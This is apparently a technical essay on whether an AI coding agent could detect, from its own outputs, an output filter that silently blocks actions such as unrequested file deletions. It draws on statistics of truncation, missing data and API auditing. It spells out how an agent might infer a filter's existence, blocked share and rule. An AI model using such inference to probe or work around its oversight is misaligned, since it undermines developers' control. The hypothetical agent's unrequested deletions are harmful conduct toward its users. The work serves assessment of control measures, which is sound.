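Many filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If the score is a polynomial in the features of the output, the set of permitted outputs is called a polynomial threshold set. In the simplest case, the polynomial has degree 1 and the score is a weighted sum of features. A score of degree 2 can also depend on pairs of features, such as a delete command combined with a path outside the project.

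De and colleagues prove that, for these sets, on the order of n^(d/2)/ε² outputs are enough for degree d, under conditions on P that hold for independent random bits, among other cases. They also prove that on the order of n^(d/2) outputs are necessary when the outputs are strings of random bits and the filter blocks about half of them. With 100 features, and again ignoring constants, the minimum is 10 outputs for degree 1, 100 for degree 2 and 10,000 for degree 4, so a filter that depends on more complicated combinations of features takes many more outputs to detect.

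Their test is easiest to follow with random bits, written as +1 or −1.

1. For each output, compute a list of features: every bit, and every product of up to d different bits.
2. Split the outputs into two batches of T and average each feature within each batch.
3. Multiply the two averages for each feature and add up the results. The total is the test statistic, M.
4. Report a filter if M is above a threshold.

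Without a filter, every feature averages zero, so M is zero on average. With a filter of degree d, at least some of the averages are nonzero, and M estimates the sum of their squares, which is positive. The test uses two batches because if it squared the averages from a single batch, random errors would always add to the total, even without a filter. Errors in separate batches are independent, so their products are as likely to be negative as positive.

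The number of outputs needed depends on the size of the remaining noise. Without a filter, M has a standard deviation of √m/T, where m is the number of features on the list. Since m is of order n^d, the noise becomes small compared with a fixed signal once T is of order n^(d/2).

Suppose each output has 99 bits and the filter passes only outputs in which most bits are +1, which blocks half of them. Each bit is then +1 about 54% of the time instead of 50%. With 100 outputs, the shift in any single bit is too small to distinguish from chance, but M combines the evidence from all 99 bits. With the outputs split into two batches of 50, M averages about 0.64 with the filter. Without it, M averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The observer would usually detect the filter but would not learn its rule. An observer who knew the rule would need only five outputs.

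The proof that fewer outputs are not enough uses a filter whose polynomial has random coefficients. If the number of outputs is well below n^(d/2), the polynomial's decisions on randomly chosen outputs are almost indistinguishable from coin flips. The outputs that pass the filter therefore look to the observer like a random selection from P, which has the same distribution as P.

### Which assumptions fail for language

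According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), the polynomial test requires the coordinates of an output drawn from P to be independent and follow the same distribution. Language is far from meeting this requirement, because each token depends on the ones before it. The observer must also know P well enough to construct features that are uncorrelated and average zero. For random bits, these features are simple products of the bits, but nobody can write them down for the distribution of a language model's responses.

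P must also be hypercontractive, which roughly means that polynomials in the coordinates rarely take values far beyond their typical size. Any fixed distribution with finitely many outcomes is hypercontractive, so a vocabulary of tokens would qualify if the tokens were independent. But the constant in the guarantee gets worse as the rarest outcome becomes less probable. Language models give some tokens a probability of less than one in a billion, so the guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

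The filter may not fit the low-degree assumption either. A filter that blocks an output when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold has degree 1 in those features. But a language model used as a filter has no obvious description as a low-degree polynomial in anything the observer can measure.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed, but detection then requires more outputs. De and colleagues note that for any known P, even if its coordinates aren't independent, on the order of n^d/ε² outputs are enough to detect a filter of degree d. However, their method is far too slow to use because it compares the data with every possible rule. Lee and colleagues give a method that needs only samples from P, not exact knowledge of it, and doesn't require independent coordinates. It requires as many outputs as learning the filter's rule would, which for degree d means on the order of n^d instead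 of n^(d/2).

None of these figures should go directly into an assessment of a language model. The lower bounds apply to particular distributions, and detecting a filter might be easier for a model. The limit (1 − α)^n holds whatever the shape of P or the filter's rule, so an assessor who has to guarantee that a model could not have detected a filter should use that limit. The other results mainly help the assessor judge how cautious that guarantee is.

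### A rule without a pattern

Suppose there are N equally likely outputs and a filter removes a random half of them. An observer who knew which half was removed would need five outputs to detect the filter, but one who didn't know would learn almost nothing until outputs started to repeat. Until then, the record is a random selection of distinct outputs, which looks the same whether they came from all N or from an unknown half.

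With a million possible outputs, a record of 100 different ones is 0.995 times as probable with the filter as without it. This is very slight evidence against the filter, because the filter leaves fewer outputs to draw from and so makes repeats slightly more likely. For the observer who knows the rule, the same 100 outputs would favour the filter by a factor of 2^100.

Repeats become likely after about √N draws from N possible outputs, just as two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. The filter halves the number of available outputs and so doubles the expected number of matching pairs. In 1,000 draws from a million outputs, the observer would expect 0.5 matching pairs without the filter and 1 with it, too few to tell the two cases apart. The test needs about 4,300 draws to reach 80% power with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the filter removes a random 1% of outputs instead of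 half, the expected number of matching pairs rises by only about 1%, and the test needs about 350,000 draws.

*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that counting repeats needs the fewest possible draws, up to a constant factor, to test whether N outputs are equally likely. *Communication and Memory Efficient Testing of Discrete Distributions* (2019) says that all the efficient tests known at the time relied on counting repeats to some extent.

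If outputs never repeat, no number of them is enough to guarantee detecting an arbitrary filter. De and colleagues show this for the bell curve by dividing the space into a grid and letting the filter remove a random selection of cells. For any number of outputs, the grid can be made so fine that probably no two outputs fall in the same cell, and the test fails. Shi and colleagues reach a more general result for an observer who has samples from two unknown distributions and wants to know how different they are. They measure the complexity of a family of sets by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the sets can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is infinite, the worst-case error rates of any test sum to at least 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

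Long responses rarely repeat. If a model had 2^100 equally likely replies to a request, it would need about 2^50 draws, or a million billion, before it could expect to see the same reply twice. Short actions repeat more often. Suppose the coding agent often faces the same situation and chooses among 100 equally likely commands. After 100 choices, it would have used about 63 different commands without a filter, but about 43 if a filter blocked a random half of the 100, so even a filter with no pattern would be easy to notice.

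Real filters usually have a pattern, because they are built to block outputs with similar content. An observer who can group outputs by content doesn't need exact repeats. The coding agent may never delete the same file twice, but it can still notice that deletions have become rarer.

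## Checking what the outputs cannot settle

The limit (1 − α)^n assumes an observer who knows P exactly. An observer who has only the filtered outputs cannot tell whether there is a filter, however many outputs there are.

### The basic impossibility

The proof takes a few lines. Start with any filtered distribution Q. One explanation for it is that there is no filter and P equals Q. To construct another, choose any α between 0 and 1 and any distribution R whose outputs never occur under Q. Let the unfiltered distribution be

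P = (1 − α)Q + αR

and let the filter block exactly the outputs that R can produce. The filter removes αR and leaves (1 − α)Q, which becomes Q after dividing by 1 − α. Every choice of α and R gives the same Q. Any series of n outputs therefore has the same probability under all of these explanations, and the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, however large n is.

If the filter can block at random, R can include outputs that also occur under Q. A filter that passes each output x with probability (1 − α)Q(x)/P(x), which is never above 1, again leaves Q.

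For the coding agent, all of the following would leave a record with unasked deletions on 1.01% of tasks.

| Unfiltered rate of unasked deletion | Share of those deletions blocked | Blocked mass (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01% | none | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 99% | 49.5% |

An agent with a mild habit of deleting files and no filter has the same record as one that would delete files on every second task without its strict filter. If an agent thought a filter was 70% likely before looking at its outputs, it should still think so afterwards.

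A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so a type of output with a probability of exactly zero would suggest a filter. But a finite record can't show that a probability is exactly zero. If the agent has never deleted a file outside the project folder in 1,000 tasks, this is good evidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. An unfiltered agent that deletes such a file once in 10,000 tasks would leave the same record about 90% of the time.

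The proof also assumes that the agent knows nothing about P, and it may no longer hold if the agent knows even a little. Suppose the agent is sure that its unfiltered rate lies between 1.5% and 2.5%. With enough outputs to establish the observed rate of 1.01%, it could conclude that a filter exists. If it also assumed that the filter blocks only deletions, it could conclude that α lies between about 0.5% and 1.5%. If its range started at 1% instead, it could not rule out having no filter. A developer who wants to rely on the impossibility result therefore needs to measure how well the model knows its own behaviour.

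### When the observer knows P but not the filter

To recover an unfiltered distribution from a filtered one, we can divide by the probability of passing:

P(x) = (1 − α)Q(x) / s(x)

Nabi and colleagues give the general conditions for this step. Every case must have some chance of appearing in the record, and the observed data must determine that chance. A filter with a fixed rule fails the first condition because s is zero for everything it blocks. Any silent filter normally fails the second.

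An observer who already knows P can use the same formula to study the filter instead:

s(x) = (1 − α)Q(x) / P(x)

If an observer knows P exactly, unlimited outputs would determine Q, and so the ratio Q/P, but not the factor 1 − α. The selection function is therefore identifiable only up to a constant. The coding agent could learn that an unasked deletion is half as likely to pass as any other output, but not whether the filter passes 50% of these deletions and 100% of other outputs (an α of 1%) or 25% of these deletions and 50% of other outputs (an α of 50.5%). The second filter is equivalent to the first followed by random blocking of half the remaining outputs. Random blocking can't be detected from a truncated record because it doesn't change the distribution of the outputs that pass.

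The record does provide a lower limit on α. Since no output can pass with a probability above 1, (1 − α)Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1 for every x, and rearranging gives

α ≥ 1 − (the smallest value of P(x)/Q(x) over all outputs)

For the agent, unrequested deletions have a ratio of 2/1.01, or 1.98, and all other permitted outputs have a ratio of 98/98.99, or 0.99. The smaller ratio means that α is at least 1%. It could be any higher value below 100%, because the coin flip could discard any share of the outputs short of all of them.

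The lower limit equals the true α only if the filter always passes at least one kind of output, and real filters may not. A filter with the error rates of Claude Code's classifier from the earlier example passes 17% of unasked deletions and 99.6% of everything else. The true α is then about 2.05%, but an observer who knew P would get a lower limit of 1.66%. The limit is lower because the filter blocks some harmless outputs by mistake, at the same rate for every kind, which looks like random blocking.

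An observer with a finite record also has to calculate the smallest ratio carefully. Suppose the agent writes a sentence with a probability of one in a million under P once in 100 outputs. The estimated Q for that sentence is 1%, so the formula would give an α of at least 99.99%. That is nonsense, because long responses nearly always contain something this improbable. The observer should instead choose a few broad categories in advance and allow for sampling error. Grouping is safe because the ratio for a group is an average of the ratios inside it, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them.

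With only two categories, deletions and everything else, the agent learns little. If it counts 11 unasked deletions in 1,050 tasks, it can be 95% confident that the rate under Q is below about 1.7%, and so that α is at least 0.3%. A single session of 50 tasks sets no lower limit on α, even if it contains no deletions, because a rate of up to 5.8% would be consistent with that.

### What the blocked outputs contained

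Suppose now that the observer knows α but not P, for example because the log marks each block without showing what the agent tried to do. The observer wants to know how often the agent would delete files if nothing stopped it. Let q be the rate among visible outputs and b the unknown rate among blocked ones. The unfiltered rate is

(1 − α)q + αb

and b can be anything from 0 to 1. The unfiltered rate therefore lies between (1 − α)q, if none of the blocked outputs were deletions, and (1 − α)q + α, if all of them were. With α at 1% and q at 1.01%, it lies between 1% and 2%. In the invented example the truth is at the upper end, but nothing in the record shows that.

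The economist Charles Manski made such worst-case intervals a standard tool. The interval's width is always α. More data makes q more precise but can't narrow the interval. If a filter blocked 20% of outputs, the interval would be at least 20 percentage points wide.

An assumption about the filter can narrow the range slightly. If the filter is at least as likely to block a deletion as any other output, the unfiltered deletion rate can't be lower than the visible rate, so the lower end rises from 1% to 1.01%. The upper end, which matters more for safety, stays at 2%.

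A survey taken before Slovenia's vote on independence shows how such an interval compares with the alternatives. The government had decided to count staying at home as a no, so it wanted to know what share of people would both attend and vote yes. Many respondents answered "don't know" to one or both questions. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) compares the estimates from several ways of handling those answers with the actual result, 88.5%.

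| Method | Estimated share voting yes |
|---|---|
| Use only people who answered every question | 92.8% |
| Assume answers are missing at random | 88.3% or 89.2%, depending on the questions used |
| Nine models of why people didn't answer | 74.1% to 89.2% |
| Worst-case interval | 69.4% to 90.4% |

The interval contains the true value but is 21 points wide. Dropping the incomplete answers gave a figure above the interval, so no way of filling in the missing answers could have produced it. Assuming that answers were missing at random worked best here, but that result doesn't transfer to a filter on deletions, because a developer built that filter to remove one kind of output.

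### Explanations that fit equally well

Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, proved that the observer cannot test whether the blocks depend on content when the data have finitely many possible values and the observer assumes nothing about the complete data. Coarsening at random extends missing at random to data that are partly hidden or grouped. Under the theorem's conditions, this assumption does not restrict the observed data, so every record fits it. Robins (2015) states the theorem with the further condition that every case has some chance of being fully observed. A filter with a fixed rule breaks that condition, but this doesn't help the observer, who can't detect the violation from the record.

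To illustrate the result, suppose again that the coding agent deletes files without asking only in clean-up tasks, which are one task in ten, and that its log shows the type of every task but hides the actions the filter blocked. In 10,000 tasks, the 1,000 clean-up tasks would produce 100 visible deletions, 800 other visible actions and 100 blocks. At least two explanations fit these counts.

- The filter blocks half of the deletions. All 100 hidden actions were deletions, and the unfiltered rate is 2%.
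- The filter blocks a random tenth of the actions in clean-up tasks. A ninth of the hidden actions were deletions, as among the visible ones, and the unfiltered rate is about 1.11%.

Both explanations predict the same log. Under the second, the blocks are missing at random because they depend only on the type of task, which the log records.

Gill and colleagues conjectured that the result would also hold for continuous data. *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption* (Cator, 2004) gives a counterexample for medical data where each patient sees a doctor once and learns only whether a disease has started. Coarsening at random then means that the time of the visit is independent of the time of onset. Suppose the study period is divided into two halves, early and late. Under independence, the share of patients who come early and are already ill is at most the share who come early times the share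 who fall ill early. The share who come late and are still healthy is at most the share who come late times the share who don't fall ill early. A share times its complement is at most 1/4, so the product of the two observed shares is at most 1/16, or 0.0625. If 40% of patients came early and ill and 40% came late and healthy, the product would be 0.16, and the assumption would be false.

The same reasoning would apply to a developer who checks each session once, at a varying time, and sees only whether a file is already gone. But as Cator points out, such data can sometimes rule out independence but never confirm it, because a dependent process can produce data that fit independence perfectly.

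### Building the harmless explanation

Molenberghs and colleagues give a general method for turning a model in which the gaps depend on hidden values into another model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

1. Fit the original model to the incomplete data.
2. Split it into a part for what is visible, including the pattern of gaps, and a part for the hidden values given what is visible.
3. Replace the second part with one that ignores the pattern of gaps.

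Only the first part affects the fit to the observed data, and the recipe doesn't change that part. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a filter judges content. Standard tests for this depend on the original model being correct, which the data can't establish.

*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) examines a complication in the third step. The recipe fills in the hidden values from the original model's distribution. In the agent's log, that model has deletions in 20% of all clean-up tasks, so the recipe would make 20 of the 100 hidden actions deletions. That brings the total to 120 deletions, of which 100, or 83%, passed. Of the 880 other actions, 800, or 91%, passed. The new model fits the log, but its blocks still depend on the hidden action, so they are not missing at random.

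Morikawa and colleagues prove that the recipe gives a model with data missing at random only when filling in the gaps does not change the distribution of the complete data, a condition they call completion-invariant missingness. If each entry is either complete or has the same part hidden, as in the agent's log, the condition holds only when the data were already missing at random. The second explanation above avoids this problem by filling the gaps from the visible clean-up tasks, but this lowers the unfiltered rate from 2% to 1.11%.

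This refinement is useful for an assessment because it shows what an observer must know to choose between the explanations. Only an observer who knew that the unfiltered rate was 2% could reject random blocking within clean-up tasks.

When a log has several kinds of gap, a redaction process that depends on hidden content can be undetectable even to an observer who knows the distribution of the complete data. In an example adapted from Morikawa and colleagues, a third of a log's entries are complete, a third hide the command, and a third hide both the command and the folder. Half of all commands are deletions, whatever the task or folder. The software redacts deletions as often as other commands, but it usually hides only the command when redacting a deletion and both items when redacting anything else. As a result, three quarters of the entries that hide only the command are deletions. The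 visible log is still exactly what random redaction would produce, because every redacted entry hides its command, so the log never shows which commands get which kind of redaction. An observer would estimate the overall rate of deletion correctly but be wrong about what individual entries contain.

### From visible gaps to silent ones

All of these results for logs assume that the observer can see where something is missing. Under truncation, the same difficulties remain and some of the remedies no longer work.

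Calculating Manski's interval requires knowing α. If α is unknown, it could be close to 100%, and the interval for the unfiltered rate stretches from 0 to 100%. An upper limit on α would be enough to give a useful interval. If a developer's public documentation stated that the filter blocks at most 3% of actions, an agent with a visible rate of 1.01% could conclude that its unfiltered rate was between about 0.98% and 3.98%. The earlier formula cannot replace this upper limit because it gives only a lower limit on α, and the observer must already know P to use it.

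The harmless explanation is simpler under truncation, because the observer can always suppose that nothing is missing and doesn't have to fill in hidden values. Knowing the type of each visible task no longer helps either, since the blocked tasks and their types are both missing from the record. If the observer has a separate list of assigned tasks, the gaps are visible again, and the record is censored rather than truncated.

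Truncation can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose two unfiltered distributions are at a total variation distance of t, and a filter on each reduces every output's probability to the lower of its probabilities in the two distributions. Each filter then blocks exactly t, and the filtered distributions are identical. For example, an agent that deletes on 1% of tasks and an agent that deletes on 2% are at a distance of 1%. If one filter wrongly blocks about 1% of the first agent's harmless outputs, and another blocks half of the second agent's deletions, deletions appear on 1.01% of tasks in both records. An observer could not tell whether training had doubled the deletion rate, even with an unlimited record and the knowledge that α was 1%.

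### Testing an average after truncation

The earlier problem of detecting a shift in the average of d-dimensional outputs shows how large a change must be to be detectable despite an unknown filter. The unfiltered average is zero if nothing has changed, and δ is its distance from zero. The observer knows a limit on the blocked mass but not which outputs the filter blocks.

For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* finds that no number of outputs is enough when δ is below about α. The argument about two distributions shows why. Bell curves with centres 0.025 apart are at a total variation distance of 1%, so filters that block 1% of outputs can make them identical.

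For slightly larger shifts the test is possible but needs many outputs. A filter that removes the top 1% of a bell curve lowers its average by about 0.027. If the centre had shifted up by the same amount, the filtered average would be zero, as if nothing had changed. The only evidence left would be the missing tail. Finding its direction among d dimensions takes at least on the order of d/α outputs, where α is the fraction removed. With 10,000 dimensions, and leaving out constants, that is a million outputs. An observer who knew the filter's rule could correct for its effect on the average and would need about 140,000.

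The most a filter can move the average of a bell curve is α√log(1/α), up to a constant factor. When δ is well above this, the observer can ignore the filter and use the ordinary test, which needs on the order of √d/δ² outputs.

Many quantities don't follow a bell curve. In *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian*, Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis (2026) study distributions about which the observer knows only that extreme values are limited on average. If the observer knows only that the standard deviation is 1, a filter can shift the average by an amount of order √α, which is much more than α when α is small.

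The coding agent can illustrate their proof that smaller changes can be undetectable. Suppose it tries to delete ten files without asking on 1% of tasks and none on the others, and a filter blocks every attempt. Without the filter, it would delete an average of 0.1 files per task, with a standard deviation of about 1. With the filter, the record contains only zeros, just like the record of an agent that never deletes anything. If the agent tried to delete 1,000 files each time instead, the unfiltered average would be 10 per task, but the record would still contain only zeros. Manski's interval works for a rate because a rate can't exceed 100%, but the number of files has no such ceiling. A developer who wants to know how much damage a filter prevents needs to look at the blocked actions.

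For shifts above the undetectable range, Wang and colleagues give a test that multiplies each pair of outputs and averages the products. This average estimates the squared distance of the filtered mean from zero, and the test reports a shift when the average is large. With an α of 1% and a standard deviation of 1, their guarantee covers shifts of 0.4 or more, which is fifteen times as far as removing the top 1% of a bell curve moves its mean.

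They can also detect smaller shifts under a stronger assumption, which is that in every direction the unfiltered median equals the mean and outputs are not too sparse near the centre. A filter that blocks a fraction α of outputs can change the share below any point by at most α. Where outputs are dense, this moves the median only a short way. Removing the top 1% of a bell curve moves the median by about 0.013 standard deviations, less than half as far as the mean, and the median moves just as little if the tail contains enormous values.

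The table below compares these cases, leaving out constants. The row for finite variance uses a standard deviation of 1.

| What the observer knows | Shifts that no amount of data can detect | Outputs needed above that |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve and the filter's rule | None | √d |
| Bell curve only | Up to about α | d at first, then √d for larger shifts |
| Finite variance only | Up to about √α | √d |
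| Median equals mean, with enough outputs near it | Up to about α | d at first, then √d for larger shifts if the variance is also finite |

The assumption about medians fails for the agent's deletions. The median number of files deleted is zero with or without the filter, while the mean is not. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the filter removes too much relative to the density near the centre, the median can move by any amount.

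### What assumptions about shape can buy

An observer can estimate how much a filter removes by assuming a normal curve, as Galton did with the trotting register. Suppose the coding agent could score the risk of each of its actions, and the visible scores looked like a bell curve with its top 1% cut off. If the agent assumed that the full curve was normal, it could estimate the cutoff and put α at 1%.

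The estimate depends entirely on what the agent assumes about the part of the curve it can't see. Suppose the bell curve describes only 90% of the agent's actions, and the other 10% are dangerous actions that all score above the cutoff. The visible scores would be the same, but α would be 10.9%. This failure is plausible for a filter on harmful behaviour, because a habit such as deleting files may form a separate cluster rather than the tail of the ordinary actions.

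Guo, Zhao and Nabi (2023), in *Sufficient Identification Conditions and Semiparametric Estimation under Missing Not at Random*, show how sensitive such results are to technical details. They study two variables, each of which can affect whether the other is missing, and assume that both come from standard families of distributions. For two normal variables with the usual straight-line relationship, their method requires the observer to know one of the two averages in advance, but this requirement disappears if the relationship has an inverse form. An observer would rarely have independent grounds for choosing between the two forms. Guo and colleagues mention worst-case bounds as an alternative to such assumptions. A variable related to the behaviour but with no effect on blocking can also help.

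A test can mislead even when a family of distributions makes the question answerable. Morikawa and colleagues test whether data fit both a normal distribution and their completion-invariant condition. In simulations with 2,000 cases, they first generated normal data with gaps that depended on hidden values. For the stronger versions of two such processes, the test rejected the combination in 20% and 42% of runs. When they instead generated data with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution and made the gaps completely random, the test rejected the combination every time. An observer who took a rejection as a sign of a content filter would have missed most of the real cases in the first simulations and raised a false alarm in every run of the second.

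The same test rejected the combination for blood measurements from 3,515 seriously ill hospital patients. Doctors may have ordered tests partly because of symptoms that the data don't include, or the measurements may not be normally distributed. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that the question has an answer for normal data if the chance of a complete record doesn't fall too quickly for extreme values. A filter that blocks everything above a cutoff violates this condition, because the chance drops to zero there. The observer usually can't check the condition from the record, because it depends on how the filter treats outputs that may be missing from the record.

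## Accounting for information beyond the outputs

An observer can't tell from filtered outputs alone whether there is a filter, because it knows neither the unfiltered distribution P nor the selection function. Knowing something about either one can help determine the other. Bhattacharya, Nabi and colleagues (2019) state in *Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs* that, for data with visible gaps, the distribution of the complete data is identifiable if and only if the probability of a complete record is. An assessor should therefore check whether the model has any of the following.

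| Extra information | What it can settle | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Visible blocks | α, and the rule if the blocked outputs stay visible | Whether anything else produces the same message |
| A reference sample from P | Whether a filter exists, and which outputs it blocks more often | Whether the model and the tasks were the same |
| A change in the filter alone | A narrower range for the unfiltered rate | What else changed at the same time |
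| Records from several known filters | P, except for outputs that every filter blocks | Which outputs can pass more than one filter |
| The same tasks run with and without the filter | Relative chances of passing, even if tasks differ | Whether the second run is really unfiltered |
| Documentation and other prior knowledge | How likely a filter is, and which rules are plausible | Whether it describes this deployment |

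### Visible blocks

A coding agent that can see when its outputs are blocked doesn't need to know P to detect the filter. One block is enough, provided nothing else could have produced the same message. With α at 1%, a session of 50 tasks contains at least one block about 39% of the time. If the blocks were silent, even an agent that knew P and the rule would detect the filter in at most 8.3% of filtered sessions of this length, with false alarms in 5% of unfiltered ones.

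The agent can also estimate α by counting blocks. Ten blocks in 1,000 tasks give an estimate of 1%, with a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. These figures assume the tasks are independent. If the 1,000 tasks came from 20 sessions and blocks within a session had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be only about 170 tasks, and the standard error would be nearly 0.8 points.

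If blocked actions stay in the context, each task also gives the agent a labelled example of what the filter does. Suppose the agent wonders whether the filter blocks a random half of unrequested deletions or exactly those outside the project folder. If the folder rule is right, every deletion will fit it, but if the filter is random, only about half will. Each deletion that fits therefore doubles the odds in favour of the folder rule. Five of them, which take about 250 tasks on average, would move even odds to 32 to 1.

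Choosing from a longer list takes more examples. A rule that mislabels at least 0.1% of outputs would match all n labels with probability at most 0.999^n. With 1,000 candidate rules, the agent needs about 9,900 labelled outputs to be 95% confident that any rule that fits them all correctly labels at least 99.9% of outputs. Only about 200 of those 9,900 would be unasked deletions. A denial that comes with a reason, as in Claude Code's auto mode, could replace many of the labelled outputs.

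The agent learns far less from passed outputs if it can't see the blocked ones. Lee and colleagues describe results going back to 1987 showing that no method can reliably learn even a straight-line boundary in a plane if it sees only points from one side and knows nothing about how the points are distributed. If no outputs appear beyond some line, the filter may have blocked them, or the model may never have produced any. The agent can tell these cases apart if it has a sample of unfiltered outputs.

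### Comparing with a reference sample

Such a reference sample could come from an unfiltered copy of the agent or from a period before the filter. The agent would then compare two measured rates of unasked deletion instead of one measured rate and an exact 2%. Chance affects both measured rates, so the agent would need about 1,900 outputs in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the filter at a 5% false-alarm rate. An agent that knew the 2% rate exactly needed about 1,000 outputs in all.

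A large reference sample reduces the number of filtered outputs needed. With ten times as many reference outputs as filtered ones, about 1,100 filtered outputs are enough. But with fewer than about 900 reference outputs, the test can't reach 80% power however many filtered outputs the agent has, because the estimate of the unfiltered rate stays too rough.

Tracking the right category helps here too. Suppose the agent has two samples of equal size and counts only deletions outside the project folder, which the filter always blocks. If it finds at least five, all in the reference sample, the chance of this split without a filter is at most 1 in 32. The agent needs about 670 outputs in each sample for an 80% chance of this result.

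Lee and colleagues show how to test for many possible rules when the observer has samples from P but no formula for it. Their main idea is to look for the strictest rule that still fits the filtered outputs.

1. Collect a reference sample from P and a sample of outputs that may have been filtered.
2. Among the candidate rules that permit nearly all of the second sample, find the one that permits the smallest share of the reference sample.
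3. Report a filter if that rule would block a substantial share of the reference sample.

For the coding agent, the rule "no deletions outside the folder" permits every filtered output but blocks about 1% of the reference sample. Without a filter, such deletions would appear in both samples, so the agent would have to reject the rule.

The test learns the filter's rule, which can require a very large number of outputs. For convex rules and bell curves in d dimensions, it needs on the order of d^√d outputs, or 10^20 for 100 dimensions, ignoring constants. The specialised test for a known bell curve needs a number of outputs proportional to d.

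Lee and colleagues also state that the reference sample need not come from P itself. Their condition, called smoothness, requires in its simplest form that no type of output be more than a fixed number of times rarer in the reference sample than among the model's outputs. A half-and-half mixture of this model's outputs and another model's would meet this condition. Smoothness helps in learning a rule, but it isn't enough to detect a filter. Suppose the reference comes from an older agent that deletes files outside the folder on 1% of tasks, and retraining has since removed the habit. The new agent's unfiltered outputs could look exactly like the old agent's filtered ones, and the reference sample would meet the condition in both cases. An old or mixed reference sample can therefore give an assessor evidence of a difference, but not necessarily of a filter.

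### Audits of model interfaces

Outside auditors already compare samples in this way to check whether companies serve the models they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents an early method. Its main simulations used 25 prompts, with an average of ten responses per prompt from each of two sources. The test scores pairs of responses to the same prompt by how many positions hold the same token. If pairs from the same source match more often than pairs from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the test reports a difference.

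The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed to save money or altered to add a watermark. It also detected most swaps between different models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed.

A content filter would be much harder to detect. Compression and watermarks can shift token probabilities throughout a response, whereas the coding agent's filter removes one response in a hundred and leaves the others unchanged. With 250 responses and 5% false alarms, no test could detect this filter more than 62% of the time, even with exact knowledge of P and the rule. An observer who counted deletions outside the folder in two samples of 250 would detect it about 11% of the time. Detection also depends on the prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly asked models to continue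 Wikipedia paragraphs, which would give an agent no reason to delete files. On those prompts α would be zero, so no number of responses would reveal the filter.

The test was less powerful in later audits under harder conditions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's power to detect compressed versions of smaller models was usually near 5%, about what guessing would achieve. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks a service's responses among those from a trusted copy of the model, because the ranks should be spread evenly if the two models match.

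*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tried both methods after allowing for settings that an honest provider might choose, such as a different temperature or a default system prompt. With 200 requests and short responses, neither method ever detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. A model that is unsure of its own P has the same problem, because it must allow for every P it considers plausible, and one of them may explain a small drop in deletions without a filter.

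*API-TAIL*'s own method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, but it relies on an excess of very unlikely responses, which a substitute model adds and a filter doesn't. It measures how unlikely each response is under the advertised model, adjusts for the general level, and counts the responses that are still far too unlikely. A filter may even lower this count if it blocks unusual behaviour.

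The auditors also usually can't tell what caused a difference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compare how often they make each choice. For some models, their 250-request audit also fails a service that has changed only its settings. They note that a difference could come from another model, an added search tool or some other change to the service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on three "shadow" providers, which sell access to other companies' models, and warns that a pass does not certify that a provider is honest.

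An observer with access to the model's token probabilities could tell some of these causes apart. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities of its first token over time. The test could detect a single step of further training. An output filter acts after the model has calculated these probabilities, so it normally leaves them unchanged. If deletions became rarer while the token probabilities stayed the same, a filter would be a better explanation than a change in the model.

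All these auditors choose their own prompts, while a deployed agent gets whatever tasks its users send. If the agent checks for a filter after every task with an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors services continuously using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that a running product of e-values ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the observer can stop at any time. Likelihood ratios are e-values. If the agent knows P and the rule, each passed output multiplies the ratio by 1/0.99, and the ratio reaches 20 after 299 outputs, the same number that a test planned in advance would need.

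### When the filter changes and the model doesn't

Economists have long worked with data in which selection depends on the outcome. In the 1970s, James Heckman studied this problem with two equations:

outcome = βx + ε

the outcome is observed if γw + ν ≥ 0

In a common application, the outcome is the wage a person could earn, which researchers observe only if the person works. Here x and w are known characteristics, and ε and ν are all other relevant factors. If ε and ν are correlated, the people with observed wages are not typical, and a simple comparison of wages can mislead. For the coding agent, the outcome could be how risky an action is, and the second equation would describe whether the filter passes it.

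Researchers who don't assume a particular shape for the errors normally need an exclusion restriction to estimate β, meaning that w includes something that affects whether the outcome is observed but not the outcome itself. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection without Exclusion*, point out that such variables are often hard to find and work out what can be learned without one. In one constructed example where the true effect is 1, their method gives a range of 0.63 to 1.00, while an earlier method with weaker assumptions gives 0.39 to 1.24.

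A filter update could provide the exclusion restriction if it changes what passes but not what the agent would do. Suppose the log shows blocks but not their content. Under the current filter, unasked deletions appear on 1% of tasks and blocks on another 1%, so the unfiltered rate of deletions is between 1% and 2%. Under an earlier, more lenient filter, deletions appeared on 1.8% of tasks and blocks on another 0.2%, so the rate was between 1.8% and 2%. If the agent's behaviour was the same in both periods, the rate must lie in both ranges, so it is at least 1.8%.

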